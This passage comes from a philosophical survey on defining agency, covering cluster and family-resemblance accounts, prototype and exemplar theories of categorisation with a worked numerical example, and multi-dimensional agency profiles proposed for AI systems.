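2. It keeps heading for an outcome when something disturbs it.
3. It represents its goals internally.
4. It plans several steps ahead.
5. It learns from what happens to it.
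6. It has norms of its own, which no designer or user set for it.

Suppose also that "agent" means anything with at least four of the six features. No feature is then necessary, since a thing that lacks any one of them can still have the other five. The smallest sufficient sets have four features, and there are 15 of them. The six sets of five and the full set of six also suffice, which makes 22 in total.

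Agents under this rule need not all have a feature in common. One might have features 1, 2, 3 and 4, another 3, 4, 5 and 6, and another 1, 2, 5 and 6. Any two of these agents share two features, but no feature belongs to all three. They form the kind of family Wittgenstein described, and the rule meets all of Gaut's conditions.

Yet the rule is exact. Six features can be present or absent in 64 combinations, of which 22 make a thing an agent and 42 do not. Having at least four of the six is a necessary and sufficient condition for being an agent, even though no single feature is necessary. One can also write the rule as 15 groups of four features joined by "or", which Longworth and Scarantino call a disjunctive definition. They think a cluster account, once repaired, is a definition of this form. Gaut's conclusion holds only if a definition has to be a single list of features, each necessary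 and all together sufficient.

The repair is needed because of an objection by the philosopher Aaron Meskin. If we add "was made on a Thursday" to Gaut's list, the longer list still meets all four conditions. Having every feature on it is sufficient for being art, having some smaller sets of them is too, the new feature isn't necessary, and every artwork still has at least one feature on the list. Being made on a Thursday would therefore count towards being art. Longworth and Scarantino block this by requiring each feature to belong to some sufficient set that would no longer be sufficient without it. In the example about agents, each of the six features belongs to 10 of the 15 smallest sufficient sets, and "was made on a Thursday" belongs to none.

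Wittgenstein anticipated part of this argument. He thought it was only playing with words to say that the things in a family do have something in common, namely the disjunction of all their shared properties. One might as well say that something runs through the whole thread, namely the overlapping of its fibres. The rule about agents isn't empty in this way, since it excludes 42 combinations, but it doesn't explain why these six features count or why four are enough. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Art* (2007), philosophers prefer to avoid definitions that merely list cases because a list without a principle gives no clue about the next case.

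Someone who thinks agency has no definition can answer that the example assumes too much, because real users of the word have never agreed on six features and their list is open. Suppose engineers built a system that ran as thousands of copies and pooled what each copy learned. Nothing on the list covers pooling, so people would have to decide whether it counted for agency, against it or not at all. The philosopher Morris Weitz made a similar argument about art in 1956. He held that a concept is open if we can imagine a case that would force us to decide whether to extend the concept to cover it, and that open concepts cannot be defined.

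Weitz's critics reply that a thing can change and remain the same thing, and that people can extend a concept for good reasons. If a principle guides the decision about the pooled copies, that principle is a better candidate for the definition of agency than the list was. If no principle guides it, it is hard to see why the decision extends the old concept instead of giving the word a new use. Weitz's followers can say that similarity to accepted cases guides the decision, but then they need to explain which similarities matter.

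The defender can also say that the features' weights depend on the purpose, so no single scoring rule defines "agent". A bacterium that swims towards sugar has perhaps three of the six features, because it senses and acts, keeps heading for sugar and has norms of its own. It is therefore not an agent under the four-feature rule. A biologist who counted norms double would give it four points and call it an agent, while a lawyer asking whether a company can be held to a contract might give norms no weight and planning a lot.

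But this gives many definitions, one for each purpose, and each could be exact. Christy Mag Uidhir and P. D. Magnus similarly concluded that people should use different concepts of art for different purposes. In *clusters without cluster concepts*, Magnus (2022) calls the cluster account a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on art reports a reply to the proposal to use different concepts, that somebody must still say what makes them all concepts of art. They might be connected through a central case. For example, a diet is healthy because it keeps people healthy, so the health of diets depends on the central case, the health of people. In the same way, a company might count as an agent because the people in it are agents. "Agent" would then have several senses, but the relation between them would be orderly enough to state.

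### Hidden relations and the definition of games

The philosopher Maurice Mandelbaum argued in 1965 that the comparison with families counts against Wittgenstein's view. Two strangers who happen to look alike do not have a family resemblance, and a daughter who looks like none of her relatives is still one of the family. People belong to a family by descent, which nobody can see by comparing faces. Games might also share something that people can't see by watching them, such as people's purpose in playing them. Someone laying out cards to tell a fortune may make exactly the same movements as someone playing patience, but for a different purpose. Mandelbaum suggested that the shared feature might be the capacity of games to absorb players or spectators in something of no practical use.

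Biology gives his objection some support. Members of a bacterial species have overlapping features because they have common ancestors, so a class that fits Beckner's description can also have a hidden relation that explains the overlap. For agents, the hidden feature might be the inner representation of a goal that Okasha proposes, which an observer who watches only behaviour could miss.

Longworth and Scarantino reply that hidden relations have not produced an agreed definition of art. After Mandelbaum's paper, philosophers tried to define art by its relation to museums, critics and the history of art, and these definitions met counterexamples just as the older ones had. A follower of Wittgenstein can also reply that people use the word "game" correctly without knowing of any hidden relation, so such a relation can't be what guides them. The second reply is good if the question is how people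 apply a word, but much weaker if the question is what the things are, because people can recognise something, such as water, without knowing what makes it what it is. Mandelbaum's argument shows that looking at agents is not enough to establish that they have nothing in common, but it doesn't identify a common feature.

Bernard Suits claimed to have found what all games have in common. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), he defined playing a game by four elements. The player tries to bring about a state of affairs that can be described without mentioning the game, such as a ball being in a hole. There are permitted means of doing so. The rules forbid more efficient means in favour of less efficient ones, so a golfer may not carry the ball to the hole and drop it in. The player accepts these rules just because they make the activity possible. In short, playing a game is a voluntary attempt to overcome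 unnecessary obstacles. Suits complained that Wittgenstein told people to look and see whether games have something in common but had not looked for long himself.

The definition handles several of the usual counterexamples. Patience needs no opponent, but the player could simply put the cards in order and instead accepts rules that make this harder. Professional golfers play for money, but they also accept the rules in order to play golf. Ring-a-ring-a-roses is harder to handle, because the children do not seem to face any obstacle. One possible answer is that it is a dance with a song and not really a game. Snakes and ladders is also hard to handle, because the dice decide everything and the player has no means to choose between.

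Wittgenstein's defenders can reply that Suits drew a boundary where ordinary speakers had none, which Wittgenstein allowed anyone to do. They can add that Wittgenstein wrote in German, where *Spiel* covers play as well as games, so Suits may have defined something narrower. How much Suits achieved depends on how far a definition may depart from ordinary speech. The same question arises for agents, since Barandiaran and colleagues' definition excludes the language models that companies sell as agents, and Russell and Norvig's includes thermostats. If a definition has to match everything people say, "agent" almost certainly has no definition. If it may depart from some uses as long as it explains the rest, a few awkward cases don't refute it, but its defender has to show that it does explain the rest.

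### Millgram's pluralism about action

The case for applying Wittgenstein's idea to agency comes mainly from Elijah Millgram. In a 2010 chapter, he defends what he calls "pluralism about action", the view that "action" and "agent", which he calls two sides of the same coin, are both family-resemblance concepts. *Nature, agency, and the nature of agency* (Walden 2018) quotes the chapter at length.

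Millgram was arguing against constitutivism, the view that some norms bind everyone because they follow from what it is to be an agent. People can avoid the rules of chess by not playing, but they cannot avoid acting, so if every action had to meet some standard to be an action, nobody could escape that standard. Millgram replies that even a person who could do nothing except play games would not be bound to do anything in particular, because nothing substantial is common to all games. If actions are as varied as games, being an agent does not commit anyone to a particular norm either.

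His evidence is that the interesting proposals about what all actions have in common have exceptions. He surveys many of them in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions*. Candace Vogler holds that an action is a series of steps towards a stopping point. Someone making a salad chops the nuts, slices the persimmons, adds the watercress, tosses it all with the dressing and is done. Friendship does not fit this pattern. Talbot Brewer describes two friends who take a motorcycle trip to Las Vegas and some years later are buying plants together. They keep revising their idea of what the friendship is about, and there is no point at which it is complete.

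Christine Korsgaard holds that an action must belong to the person as a whole, so what only a part of the person produces is not a full action. She compares a person to a state with a constitution. Millgram points out that states can also leave most activity to markets. Nobody can attribute a market's outcome to the state, but a market still coordinates what people do, and it isn't clear why a person could not be organised in the same way. *Segmented Agency* (Millgram 2013) extends this criticism to the common assumption that an agent has fitted its goals and judgements into one consistent pattern. Millgram argues that people take up one specialism after another, and that what counts as a good reason can change when they do.

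Carla Bagnoli argues that improvisation does not fit well with the usual assumption that actions are deliberate, purposive and guided. Nomy Arpaly doubts that there is a real division between full action and "mere activity", because the supposed marks of full action are all matters of degree.

Defenders of a definition can often save it by saying that the exception is not an action in the full sense. Vogler could say that the trip to Las Vegas was an action and the friendship is something else. This is reasonable when there is an independent reason to separate the two, but if the only reason is that the friendship doesn't fit, the same reply would protect the definition from any counterexample. Millgram's survey also shows that the theorists seldom explain why rival accounts are wrong. Their disagreement is weaker evidence for the family-resemblance view, since nobody has yet made much effort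 to settle it.

Millgram has another argument that does not rely on exceptions. He thinks the competing accounts of action are different models of process control, meaning ways of organising what a system does from moment to moment. Computer programmers have such models too. They had to invent modular programming, which builds a large program out of separate parts that each have their own job, and it changed the field. He says it would be crazy for computer scientists to argue over which style of programming is metaphysically necessary. They ask which styles they can devise and what each is good for. He suggests that philosophers should ask the same questions about action, since structured action is also something people had to achieve.

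The comparison explains well why each rival account seems right about some actions, but it does less to settle whether "agent" has a definition. One can define a program, roughly as a set of instructions that a computer can carry out, without mentioning any programming style. Similarly, agents might be organised in indefinitely many ways and still have in common that something organises what they do in pursuit of their goals. The programming argument is effective against anyone who builds one style of organisation into the definition of action, including Vogler and Korsgaard.

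Zardai (2016), in *What are Actions?*, defends another kind of pluralism, which is easier to combine with definitions. He argues that "action" can mean either a thing done, such as running four miles, or a particular person's doing of it. Some doings are events, some are processes and some are cases of causing something. If he is right, no single definition could succeed, because the question "What are actions?" has several meanings. But each category could have its own definition, so the failure of single definitions would not show that actions are linked only by overlapping similarities.

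### Do past failures show that there is no definition?

Walden asks why Millgram's exceptions should count as evidence that agency is a family-resemblance concept, when they might only show that philosophers haven't yet found the right account. Millgram could reply, though he doesn't quite do so, with a pessimistic induction that every attempt so far has failed, so the next one probably will too.

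Walden replies that this induction begs the question. Induction works only when old cases are similar enough to new ones to be a guide to them. If agents are as varied as the family-resemblance view claims, attempts to say what they have in common cannot support an induction. He adds that "game" is different because people invented games, so we can be fairly confident that games have no deep, hidden nature. The two sides disagree about whether agency has one.

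This objection is not entirely convincing, because the induction is about proposed definitions, not agents. The proposals could all share some feature that makes them fail, however different the agents are. A more damaging objection is that the failed proposals are a poor sample. For instance, the failure of the behavioural definitions of goal-directedness counts mainly against other behavioural definitions. Many of the accounts Millgram surveys were meant to support a theory of practical reasoning, often one with moral conclusions, so their proponents had reasons to choose demanding conditions that would have exceptions.

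Repeated failure to define a concept still gives some inductive support to the claim that it has no classical definition. Longworth and Scarantino say this of art, though they add that the failures come nowhere near proving the claim. They also note that the same difficulty affects most concepts that interest philosophers, including knowledge, causation, emotion and action itself. This could mean that few concepts have definitions, or that testing definitions by imaginary counterexamples is too demanding. Games are a reason for caution about concluding that a concept has no definition, because Suits published a definition of them 25 years after Wittgenstein's book, which had persuaded many philosophers that there was none to find.

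Walden gives a different answer to the programming argument. If agency must lack a fixed nature, as the argument suggests, somebody has to explain why, and the explanation will describe what agency is like. Millgram, for example, explains it by contrasting human beings with an imaginary species he calls Piltdown Man, whose members look at their environment when they are born, load a suitable program and run it until they die. Human beings can replace their program when it works badly. But then all human agents have the ability to reprogram themselves, and that ability is part of their nature. Walden argues that Kant and Sartre run into the same problem when they say that instinct or circumstances do not settle how a human being lives, because being unsettled in this way is itself a distinguishing feature.

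He concludes that agency does have a nature, but one that is permanently open to dispute. He borrows the idea of an essentially contested concept from the philosopher W. B. Gallie, who applied it to art. Artists have to make something new, because the merely familiar is not good art, but it must also be something an audience could recognise as art. They therefore keep pushing at the boundary of art, and audiences accept some of the results and reject others. People who invent new ways of living are in the same position. A person can't become a professor of French just by deciding to be one, because students and colleagues have to treat them as one. Too much novelty makes this cooperation impossible, but there is no fixed limit to what people may come to accept.

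Walden's view differs from the family-resemblance view, on which a category merely happens to lack a common feature. Walden traces the dispute over who counts as an agent to the kind of thing human agency is, so the dispute goes beyond uncertainty over borderline cases. This view also blocks the constitutivist without any counterexample. Whenever a philosopher says that agents must follow some principle, somebody can try to live without it, and whether that person still counts as an agent is part of the dispute.

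Walden's account applies to agents who can think about how to live and who need others to recognise what they are doing. A wasp does neither, so his argument cannot show that the wider category, which includes insects, is essentially contested. Most of Millgram's exceptions are also about human action, and they are good evidence against the view that all human action has one structure. Showing that humans, insects, companies and AI systems share only a family resemblance would require comparing them with each other. A philosopher could accept everything Millgram says about human action and still hold that all four meet some weaker condition, such as having goals.

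## The view that agents are recognised by likeness to typical examples

Wittgenstein told his readers to look at games and notice how their features overlap. In the 1970s psychologists began to measure this kind of overlap in everyday categories such as furniture and fruit. They found that people treat some members of a category as much better examples than others. For instance, people consider a chair a better example of furniture than a radio. If "agent" works like "furniture", people may have one or more typical agents in mind and call other things agents when they are similar enough to these.

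Psychologists disagree about what people compare new cases with. According to prototype theory, people compare them with a summary of the category's typical features. Someone deciding whether an unfamiliar animal is a dog would compare it with a general idea of a dog as a furry, four-legged thing that barks. According to exemplar theory, they would compare it with particular dogs they remember, such as a neighbour's spaniel.

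### What makes an example typical

Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, tested whether the most typical members of a category share the most features with other members. They chose six categories (furniture, vehicles, fruit, weapons, vegetables and clothing) and 20 items from each, ranging from very good examples to poor ones. Other people had already rated these items on a seven-point scale for how well each fitted their idea or image of the category. Rosch and Mervis then gave 400 psychology students six items each and asked them to list as many attributes of each item as they could in 90 seconds.

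Each attribute received a score equal to the number of items in the category that had it. If eight of the 20 pieces of furniture had legs, for instance, "has legs" would add eight points to a chair's score. An item's family-resemblance score was the sum of these points. The ranking by this score closely matched the ranking by typicality, with correlations from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

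Hardly any attribute belonged to all 20 members of a category. Four of the categories had one such attribute and two had none, and some of the common attributes, such as "you eat it" for fruit, also applied to many things outside the category. But the five most typical vehicles had 36 attributes in common, while the five least typical had only two. For fruit the numbers were 16 and zero. Rosch and Mervis think this explains why definitions seem plausible. Students who heard about the results insisted that the members of each category had many features in common, although they could not name any without counterexamples. They were probably thinking of the best examples, which do have many in common. Someone who pictures a few adults going about their business may likewise notice that they all have beliefs, make plans and can give reasons, and conclude that agents in general do.

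Typical members also have less in common with neighbouring categories. Using pictures, Rosch and Mervis found that the more typical a car was, the fewer attributes it shared with trucks, buses and motorcycles (a correlation of −0.86). The same was true of chairs compared with sofas, stools and cushions (−0.67).

These correlations do not show that shared features cause typicality, because people had known the categories for years. Rosch and Mervis therefore invented some. One consisted of six strings of letters:

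JXPHM, XPHMQ, PHMQB, HMQBL, MQBLF, QBLFS

No letter occurs in all six strings, and those in the middle of the list share more letters with the rest than those at the ends do. Ten students learned to tell strings like these from a second set that shared no letters with the first. They saw the letters of each string in a jumbled order. After practice, they took 560 milliseconds on average to classify the two middle strings, 617 for the next two and 692 for the two at the ends. They had also made fewer errors on the middle strings while learning, and afterwards ranked them as the best examples. These differences disappeared when every string shared the same number of letters with the others. Overlap alone can therefore make some members of a category seem more typical than others.

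The experiments are less informative about what puts something in a category. Rosch and Mervis started with 20 things that everybody already counted as furniture, so their score measures how typical a known member is. They also expected the same principle to hold in categories with defining features, and people do rate some odd numbers as better examples than others. So even if people agree that a human is a better example of an agent than an insect is, "agent" may still have a definition.

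### Comparing a new case with remembered ones

Rosch and Mervis described how categories are structured but did not propose how the mind uses that structure. Prototype theory proposes that people work out the central tendency of a category and classify new things by their distance from it. This view had good evidence in its favour. In one common experiment, people learn to sort patterns into groups and then see the central pattern of each group for the first time. They classify it almost as quickly and accurately as the patterns they practised on. Over several days they also forget the practised patterns faster than the central one.

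Medin and Schaffer (1978), in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, argued that people could do all this by remembering only individual examples. The central pattern is easy to classify because it resembles many stored patterns from its own group and few from any other. Forgetting makes stored patterns harder to tell apart, which harms the classification of practised patterns more than that of the central pattern, because people had recognised the practised patterns individually but had always classified the central one by its likeness to others.

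Medin and Schaffer also proposed that people judge overall similarity by multiplying the similarities of individual features instead of adding them. Each feature's similarity lies between 0 and 1, with 1 meaning no difference. For example, a shop mannequin is like a human being in shape, size and clothing, but people don't classify it as one because it isn't alive. Adding the similarities could let the likenesses outweigh this difference, whereas multiplying them makes the overall similarity close to zero if any one value is close to zero. A feature can therefore work almost like a necessary condition without anyone having a definition in mind.

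One of their experiments tested prototype theory against exemplar theory. Thirty-two people learned to sort nine cards showing geometric shapes into groups A and B, with feedback after each answer. The cards differed in colour, form, size and number, and each feature had two possible values, written here as 1 and 0. The typical A card would be 1111. Card 1110, in group A, matches it on three features, while card 1010, also in A, matches it on only two, so prototype theory predicts that 1110 is easier to learn. But 1010 differs by a single feature from two other A cards and from no B card, whereas 1110 differs by a single feature from one A card and two B cards, so exemplar theory predicts that 1010 is easier. People made 3.3 errors on average while learning 1010 and 4.9 while learning 1110.

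The result counts against a simple prototype theory, at least for small artificial categories. The task was hard, and only 19 of the 32 people managed to sort all nine cards without a mistake. In a test after training, people still did better on 1010 than on 1110, but the difference was not statistically reliable.

Robert Nosofsky turned the exemplar theory into a general mathematical model. Let i be the thing to classify and j a stored example. The distance between them is

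d(i, j) = Σ_m w_m × |x_im − x_jm|

where x_im is the value of i on feature m, and w_m is the weight, or amount of attention, that the person gives to that feature. Similarity falls as distance grows:

s(i, j) = exp(−c × d(i, j))

The number c sets how steeply it falls. With c = 1, two things that match on every feature have a similarity of 1, and things at distances of 1, 2 and 3 have similarities of about 0.37, 0.14 and 0.05. Because exp(−1) × exp(−1) = exp(−2), each extra difference multiplies the similarity by a fraction, as Medin and Schaffer proposed. The probability that someone puts i in category A is A's share of the total similarity:

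P(A | i) = (sum of s(i, j) over the stored members of A) / (sum of s(i, k) over all stored examples)

One experiment seemed to count against exemplar models, which assume that people store only particular cases. People learned which of two clubs individuals belonged to from descriptions of their age, education and marital status. Afterwards they were most confident about the club of the two most typical descriptions, which they had never seen. But when asked which descriptions they had seen before, they were most confident about some that the experimenters had shown often. Other psychologists concluded that people must store an abstract summary as well as particular cases. Nosofsky, in *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality*, reproduced both results with stored cases alone. He assumed that people choose a club by its share of a description's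 total similarity to the stored cases, and judge whether the description is familiar by that total. With one adjustable number, the model's rankings had correlations of 0.95 and 0.94 with people's rankings.

These studies do not show that people classify agents by remembered examples, because nobody learns the word "agent" in an hour of sorting cards while an experimenter corrects each answer. On an exemplar theory, though, a person, an insect and a company can all be typical agents even if they have little in common, and a new thing needs to resemble only one of them closely to count as an agent. On a prototype theory, a single prototype would have to average the three, and the result might not resemble any of them much.

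### Which agent is the typical one?

In *Teleology* (1976), Andrew Woodfield started from the case of a human being who wants something. Reviewing the book, Quilici Gonzales, Teixeira and Oliveira (1983) illustrate his analysis with a man who takes an antibiotic in order to cure his flu. According to Woodfield, this means that the man took it because he wanted to cure his flu and believed the antibiotic would help. The full version adds that the want and the belief must produce a desire to take the antibiotic, and that this desire, together with the belief that the moment is right, must lead to an inner state that controls the action. This seems to handle Davidson's climber, whose hands slip because his own intention unnerves him, since no such state controls the slip.

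If only things that fit this core concept could have goals, simple animals and machines would have none. Woodfield therefore distinguished it from a broader concept, which covers any behaviour produced by an inner state sufficiently analogous to wanting. He was willing to exclude thermostats. In his view, it seems natural to say a thermostat aims at a certain temperature partly because somebody built it for that purpose, and we wrongly transfer the builder's aim to the device.

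Woodfield looked to inner states because he had tried to define goals by combining flexible behaviour with benefit to the organism, and thought the definition failed. He imagined a calf with a genetic defect that makes it suck the tip of the cow's tail instead of the teat. He held that sucking the tail is the calf's goal, although it does the calf no good. The case is also awkward for Bedau's proposal that goals require something of value to the creature. Bedau could reply that the calf is trying to feed, which would be good for it, but in the wrong way.

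Nagel objected that Woodfield's broader concept would leave out some processes that plainly have goals, such as a tadpole's development into a frog. Any inner state that directs this process is presumably a complicated arrangement of the tadpole's genetic material, which Nagel did not think resembled a desire or a belief in any useful sense. Okasha agrees that bodily development is not much like deliberately pursuing a goal.

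How damaging this is depends on whether the tadpole's development really has a goal. Nagel was sure it does, but Woodfield could answer that it has one only by a weak analogy, and that this is why people are less comfortable attributing a goal to it than to a hunting cat. Okasha thinks a view of this kind may be defensible, and that biologists who attribute goals may to some extent be describing nature in human terms. But if a weak analogy is enough for the tadpole, it is hard to see why it isn't enough for the thermostat, which at least works by feedback, so Woodfield needs to say which analogies count.

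Critics also doubt the core of the account. *Woodfield's Analysis of Teleology* denies that all goals are desired. A conscript ordered to march to a town may have the goal of reaching it without wanting to get there, although Woodfield could reply that he marches because he wants to avoid punishment. Quilici Gonzales and colleagues accept the analysis but suspect that desire and belief are as hard to explain as goals.

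In *Why people are atypical agents* (2002), the philosopher and economist Don Ross argues that philosophers have been wrong to treat competent adults as the typical agents. He thinks work in the behavioural sciences suggests that the concept can be applied more consistently if its typical cases are simple systems governed by feedback, such as insects. People are then agents by extension, as countries and corporations are. His reasons come partly from economics, where an agent is something with consistent preferences. An insect's preferences stay much the same throughout its life, so one insect corresponds fairly neatly to one agent, but a person's preferences change and sometimes reverse, so it is less clear that one person is a single agent for a whole lifetime.

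Ross is more generous to the wasp at her burrow than many philosophers are. Her endless checking looks like a failure of agency if the standard is a reflective adult, but Ross thinks the adult is the case that needs special treatment. This departs from what most people have in mind when they talk about agents, which he can accept because he is recommending a better use of the word rather than describing the existing one.

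A third proposal comes from an online discussion among alignment researchers. One of them took as the paradigm a system that explicitly represents some way the future could be, considers a range of plans, and carries out one that seems likely to bring that future about. On this proposal, calling any other system goal-directed means that it is relevantly similar to the paradigm. Another participant thought this was close to Dennett's view. The first replied that Dennett counts only the similarities that help with prediction as relevant, whereas the new proposal leaves open which similarities are relevant and allows a system's internal workings to matter.

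Woodfield and the alignment researcher both take as their typical agent something that forms a picture of its goal and acts on that picture. The researcher does not share Woodfield's requirement that it have desires, so on the researcher's account a computer program could be a paradigm agent instead of an agent by analogy. A chess program that compares thousands of lines of play and picks the one most likely to win would already be close to the paradigm.

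### A worked example

Nosofsky's formulas can show how much depends on these choices. In the codes below, which are stipulated for illustration, 1 means having a feature and 0 means lacking it.

| | Holds an outcome against disturbance | Starts its own activity | Acts directly on the world | Plans | Acts on reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Insect | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
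| Thermostat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Chatbot | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Table | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One could dispute several of these codes. The chatbot here only answers. It gets a 1 for planning because it can work out a plan when asked, and a 1 for acting on reasons because its answers change when someone gives it a good argument. Philosophers who think that reasons require beliefs, and that chatbots have no beliefs, would change the code for acting on reasons to 0.

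Suppose someone has stored one agent, a human, and one non-agent, a table. All five features have a weight of 1, and c is 1. The thermostat differs from the human on three features and from the table on two, so its similarity to the human is exp(−3), or 0.050, and its similarity to the table is exp(−2), or 0.135. The agents' share of the total similarity is 0.050 / (0.050 + 0.135) = 0.27, so the model predicts that this person would call the thermostat an agent about a quarter of the time.

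Now suppose the person has also learned that an insect is an agent. The thermostat differs from the insect on only one feature, which adds 0.368 to its similarity to agents. The agents' share becomes (0.050 + 0.368) / (0.050 + 0.368 + 0.135) = 0.76, so the thermostat now probably counts as an agent, although its own features are the same.

If the human is again the only stored agent but planning and acting on reasons count double, the chatbot is at a distance of 3 from the human and the insect at a distance of 4, so the chatbot's share rises from 0.27 to 0.73 and the insect's falls from 0.73 to 0.27.

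| Stored agents | Weights | Human | Insect | Thermostat | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Equal | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Human and insect | Equal | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.29 |
| Insect | Equal | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.05 |
| Human | Planning and reasons doubled | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.73 |

The third row of results corresponds roughly to Ross's proposal. The human is less similar to the insect (0.14) than the thermostat is (0.37), but still gets a share of 0.95 because a human is even less like a table. On this model, something can be a clear member of a category without being a typical one, so Ross's claim that people are atypical agents makes good sense.

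The choice of non-agents also matters. If the human is the only stored agent but tables and thermostats are both stored as non-agents, the insect's share with equal weights drops from 0.73 to 0.24, because an insect is more like a thermostat than like a human on these five features. Changing c matters less when there is one stored example on each side. With c = 2, the thermostat's share in the first case falls from 0.27 to 0.12, which makes the verdict firmer but does not reverse it.

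The model gives degrees, but adding a cut-off turns it into a rule. If the model stores a human and a table and weights the features equally, anything with at least three of the five features has a share above one half, and anything with fewer has a share below it. This is the same type of rule as "at least four features out of six" in the discussion of cluster concepts, so someone who classifies agents by likeness to a typical case could be following a definition without knowing it.

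### Goodman's complaint about similarity

The philosopher Nelson Goodman thought that calling two things similar tells us almost nothing until we say in what respect. In "Seven Strictures on Similarity" (1972), he gave the example of luggage at an airport. A bystander may notice the colour and shape of the bags, but the pilot cares about their weight and the passengers about who owns them and where they are going. Which bags are most alike depends on who is comparing them and why.

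He also argued that counting shared properties doesn't help. If any group of things counts as a property that its members share, then any two things have as many properties in common as any other two. The five things in the example above form eight groups that contain both the human and the insect, and eight that contain both the human and the table. The human is more like the insect than like the table only if some groups matter more than others, and we can't use similarity to decide which ones.

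The worked example has the same problem in a milder form. Its five features were chosen in advance. If we add two more, "uses language" and "answers questions", which the human and the chatbot have and the others lack, and weight all the features equally, the chatbot's share rises to 0.73 and the insect's falls to 0.27, as they did when planning and reasons counted double. Someone can therefore make chatbots count as agents by dividing their abilities into several features, or get the opposite result by dividing bodily abilities instead.

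Psychologists can reply that, for the categories they study, they estimate the weights from people's responses rather than choosing them to suit themselves. Nosofsky and Johansen accept that similarity depends on context, but say that it changes systematically as people shift their attention from one feature to another. In Medin and Schaffer's theory, too, differences on a feature count for more when people attend to it. If researchers estimate the weights from some cases and then use them to predict how people classify others, similarity helps explain those classifications.

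This reply works less well when the question is whether chatbots are agents. In the laboratory, the experimenter decides which answers are correct, and people can learn to attend to the features that predict them. No experimenter decides whether a chatbot is an agent. If a philosopher adjusts the weights of the features until the chatbot gets the preferred classification, its likeness to a typical agent cannot be the reason for that classification.

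The alignment researcher who proposed the test of relevant similarity saw this gap as an advantage, because it makes people ask why they want to know whether a system is goal-directed. The weights would then vary with the purpose, as they can in a cluster account. Goodman could accept this, but then which features matter would depend on the purpose, and the typical agent would mainly be a convenient way of listing them.

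### How people sort and what a thing is

Even a perfect model of how people classify agents might not explain what makes something an agent, just as the look and taste of water are not what makes it water. Someone who judged mammals by their likeness to cows and dogs might exclude whales, but would defer to a biologist. Furniture is different, because nobody expects a scientist to discover that radios were furniture all along. If most people stopped calling radios furniture, there would be little reason to say they were wrong.

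If "agent" is like "furniture", how people sort things is nearly all the evidence there can be about what counts as an agent, so the experiments on when people see something as an agent are the most relevant evidence. If it is like "mammal", membership depends on a deeper fact, and those experiments show only people's initial impressions. The inner representation of a goal that Okasha favours would be such a fact. People who judge a system by its resemblance to a human might then be wrong, for example by denying that a plain-looking program has goals or by crediting a friendly chatbot with them.

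The three proposals about the typical agent need different evidence because they have different aims. Woodfield was analysing what people mean when they say that something has a purpose, so it would be a problem for him if most people called the tadpole's development goal-directed without seeing any likeness to wanting. It would not be a problem for Ross, who thinks people start from the wrong example. His proposal succeeds or fails by whether scientists who start from insects describe behaviour more consistently. The alignment researcher's paradigm has to pick out the similarities that make a system behave like the paradigm in the respects that worry people, but it does not have to match ordinary speech or the behavioural sciences. To find out whether planning produces this behaviour more reliably than, say, persistence, researchers have to study systems that have one without the other.

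## The view that agency is a profile on several scales

If planning and persistence can occur separately, researchers can record how much of each a system has without deciding whether it is an agent. Several accounts of AI systems since 2023 take this approach, scoring a system on separate scales and treating the set of scores as its agency profile. A cluster account also starts from a list of features, but uses the list to decide whether something is an agent.

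### The first scales

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, listed four characteristics that tend to increase an AI system's agency, especially in combination:

- **Underspecification:** how far the system can reach a goal when nobody has told it how.
- **Directness of impact:** how far its actions affect the world without a person in between.
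- **Goal-directedness:** how far it acts as if its designers had built or trained it to achieve a particular measurable objective.
- **Long-term planning:** how far its decisions depend on one another over time, or its predictions reach into the future.

Their example is a literature review. With a search engine, the user types the queries, picks the papers, reads them and writes the text. A more agentic system would need to be given only the topic. They chose the word "agency" to counter the view that developers fully control what their systems do, and added that a system's agency does not reduce the responsibility of the people who build it.

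Chan and colleagues do not treat agency as something a system simply has or lacks. But they also say that many factory robots "are autonomous but do not have agency", because the robots' actions affect only the product they are making. The four characteristics don't clearly support this claim. A welding robot affects the world directly and acts as if it had an objective, although it plans little and has exact instructions. Perhaps one or two characteristics are not enough, but then the account has an unstated minimum. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a catalogue of agentic AI systems, uses the same list and covers systems that show a combination of the four "to some significant degree". This makes agency a cluster concept again, with a vague cut-off.

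In December 2023, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues at OpenAI proposed a similar measure in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*. They defined a system's "agenticness" by four components: the complexity of the goals it can achieve, the complexity of the environments it can achieve them in, how well it adapts to unexpected circumstances, and how far it can act with little supervision. They saw no clear line between agents and systems like GPT-4.

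They also wanted to keep agenticness separate from how general a system's abilities are, but their components make this difficult. Goal complexity includes how wide a range of goals the system can achieve, so a system that answers questions about both law and programming scores higher than one that only sorts questions into the two subjects. Similarly, a program that plays every board game expertly scores higher on environmental complexity than a chess program.

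### Dung's five dimensions

In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, the philosopher Leonard Dung describes a system's profile as a point in a five-dimensional space. Dung applies the idea to animals and people as well as machines.

| Dimension | Minimal level | High level |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeks out or maintains certain states in many situations | Chooses actions by the value of their outcomes |
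| Autonomy | Starts its own activity | Also relies on learning more than on built-in knowledge |
| Efficacy | Acts on a physical or virtual environment while a person supervises | Acts on the physical world without help or monitoring |
| Planning | Has learned that some outcomes are useful steps towards others | Forms coherent plans over long periods |
| Intentionality | Has beliefs that it can combine and revise | Can also reflect on its reasons and endorse or reject them |

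A chatbot that only answers prompts has an uneven profile. Dung grants it minimal goal-directedness, since the best way to predict a large language model is to attribute to it the goal of predicting text accurately. But it has no autonomy, because it does nothing until somebody prompts it, and no efficacy, because a person has to act on what it writes. People with locked-in syndrome, who can move only their eyes, also lack efficacy, although they score highly on everything else. The sphex wasp, which repeatedly checks her burrow, acts unprompted and changes the physical world directly. Her routine would score low on planning, however, because Dung counts sensitivity to useful steps only if the creature has learned it.

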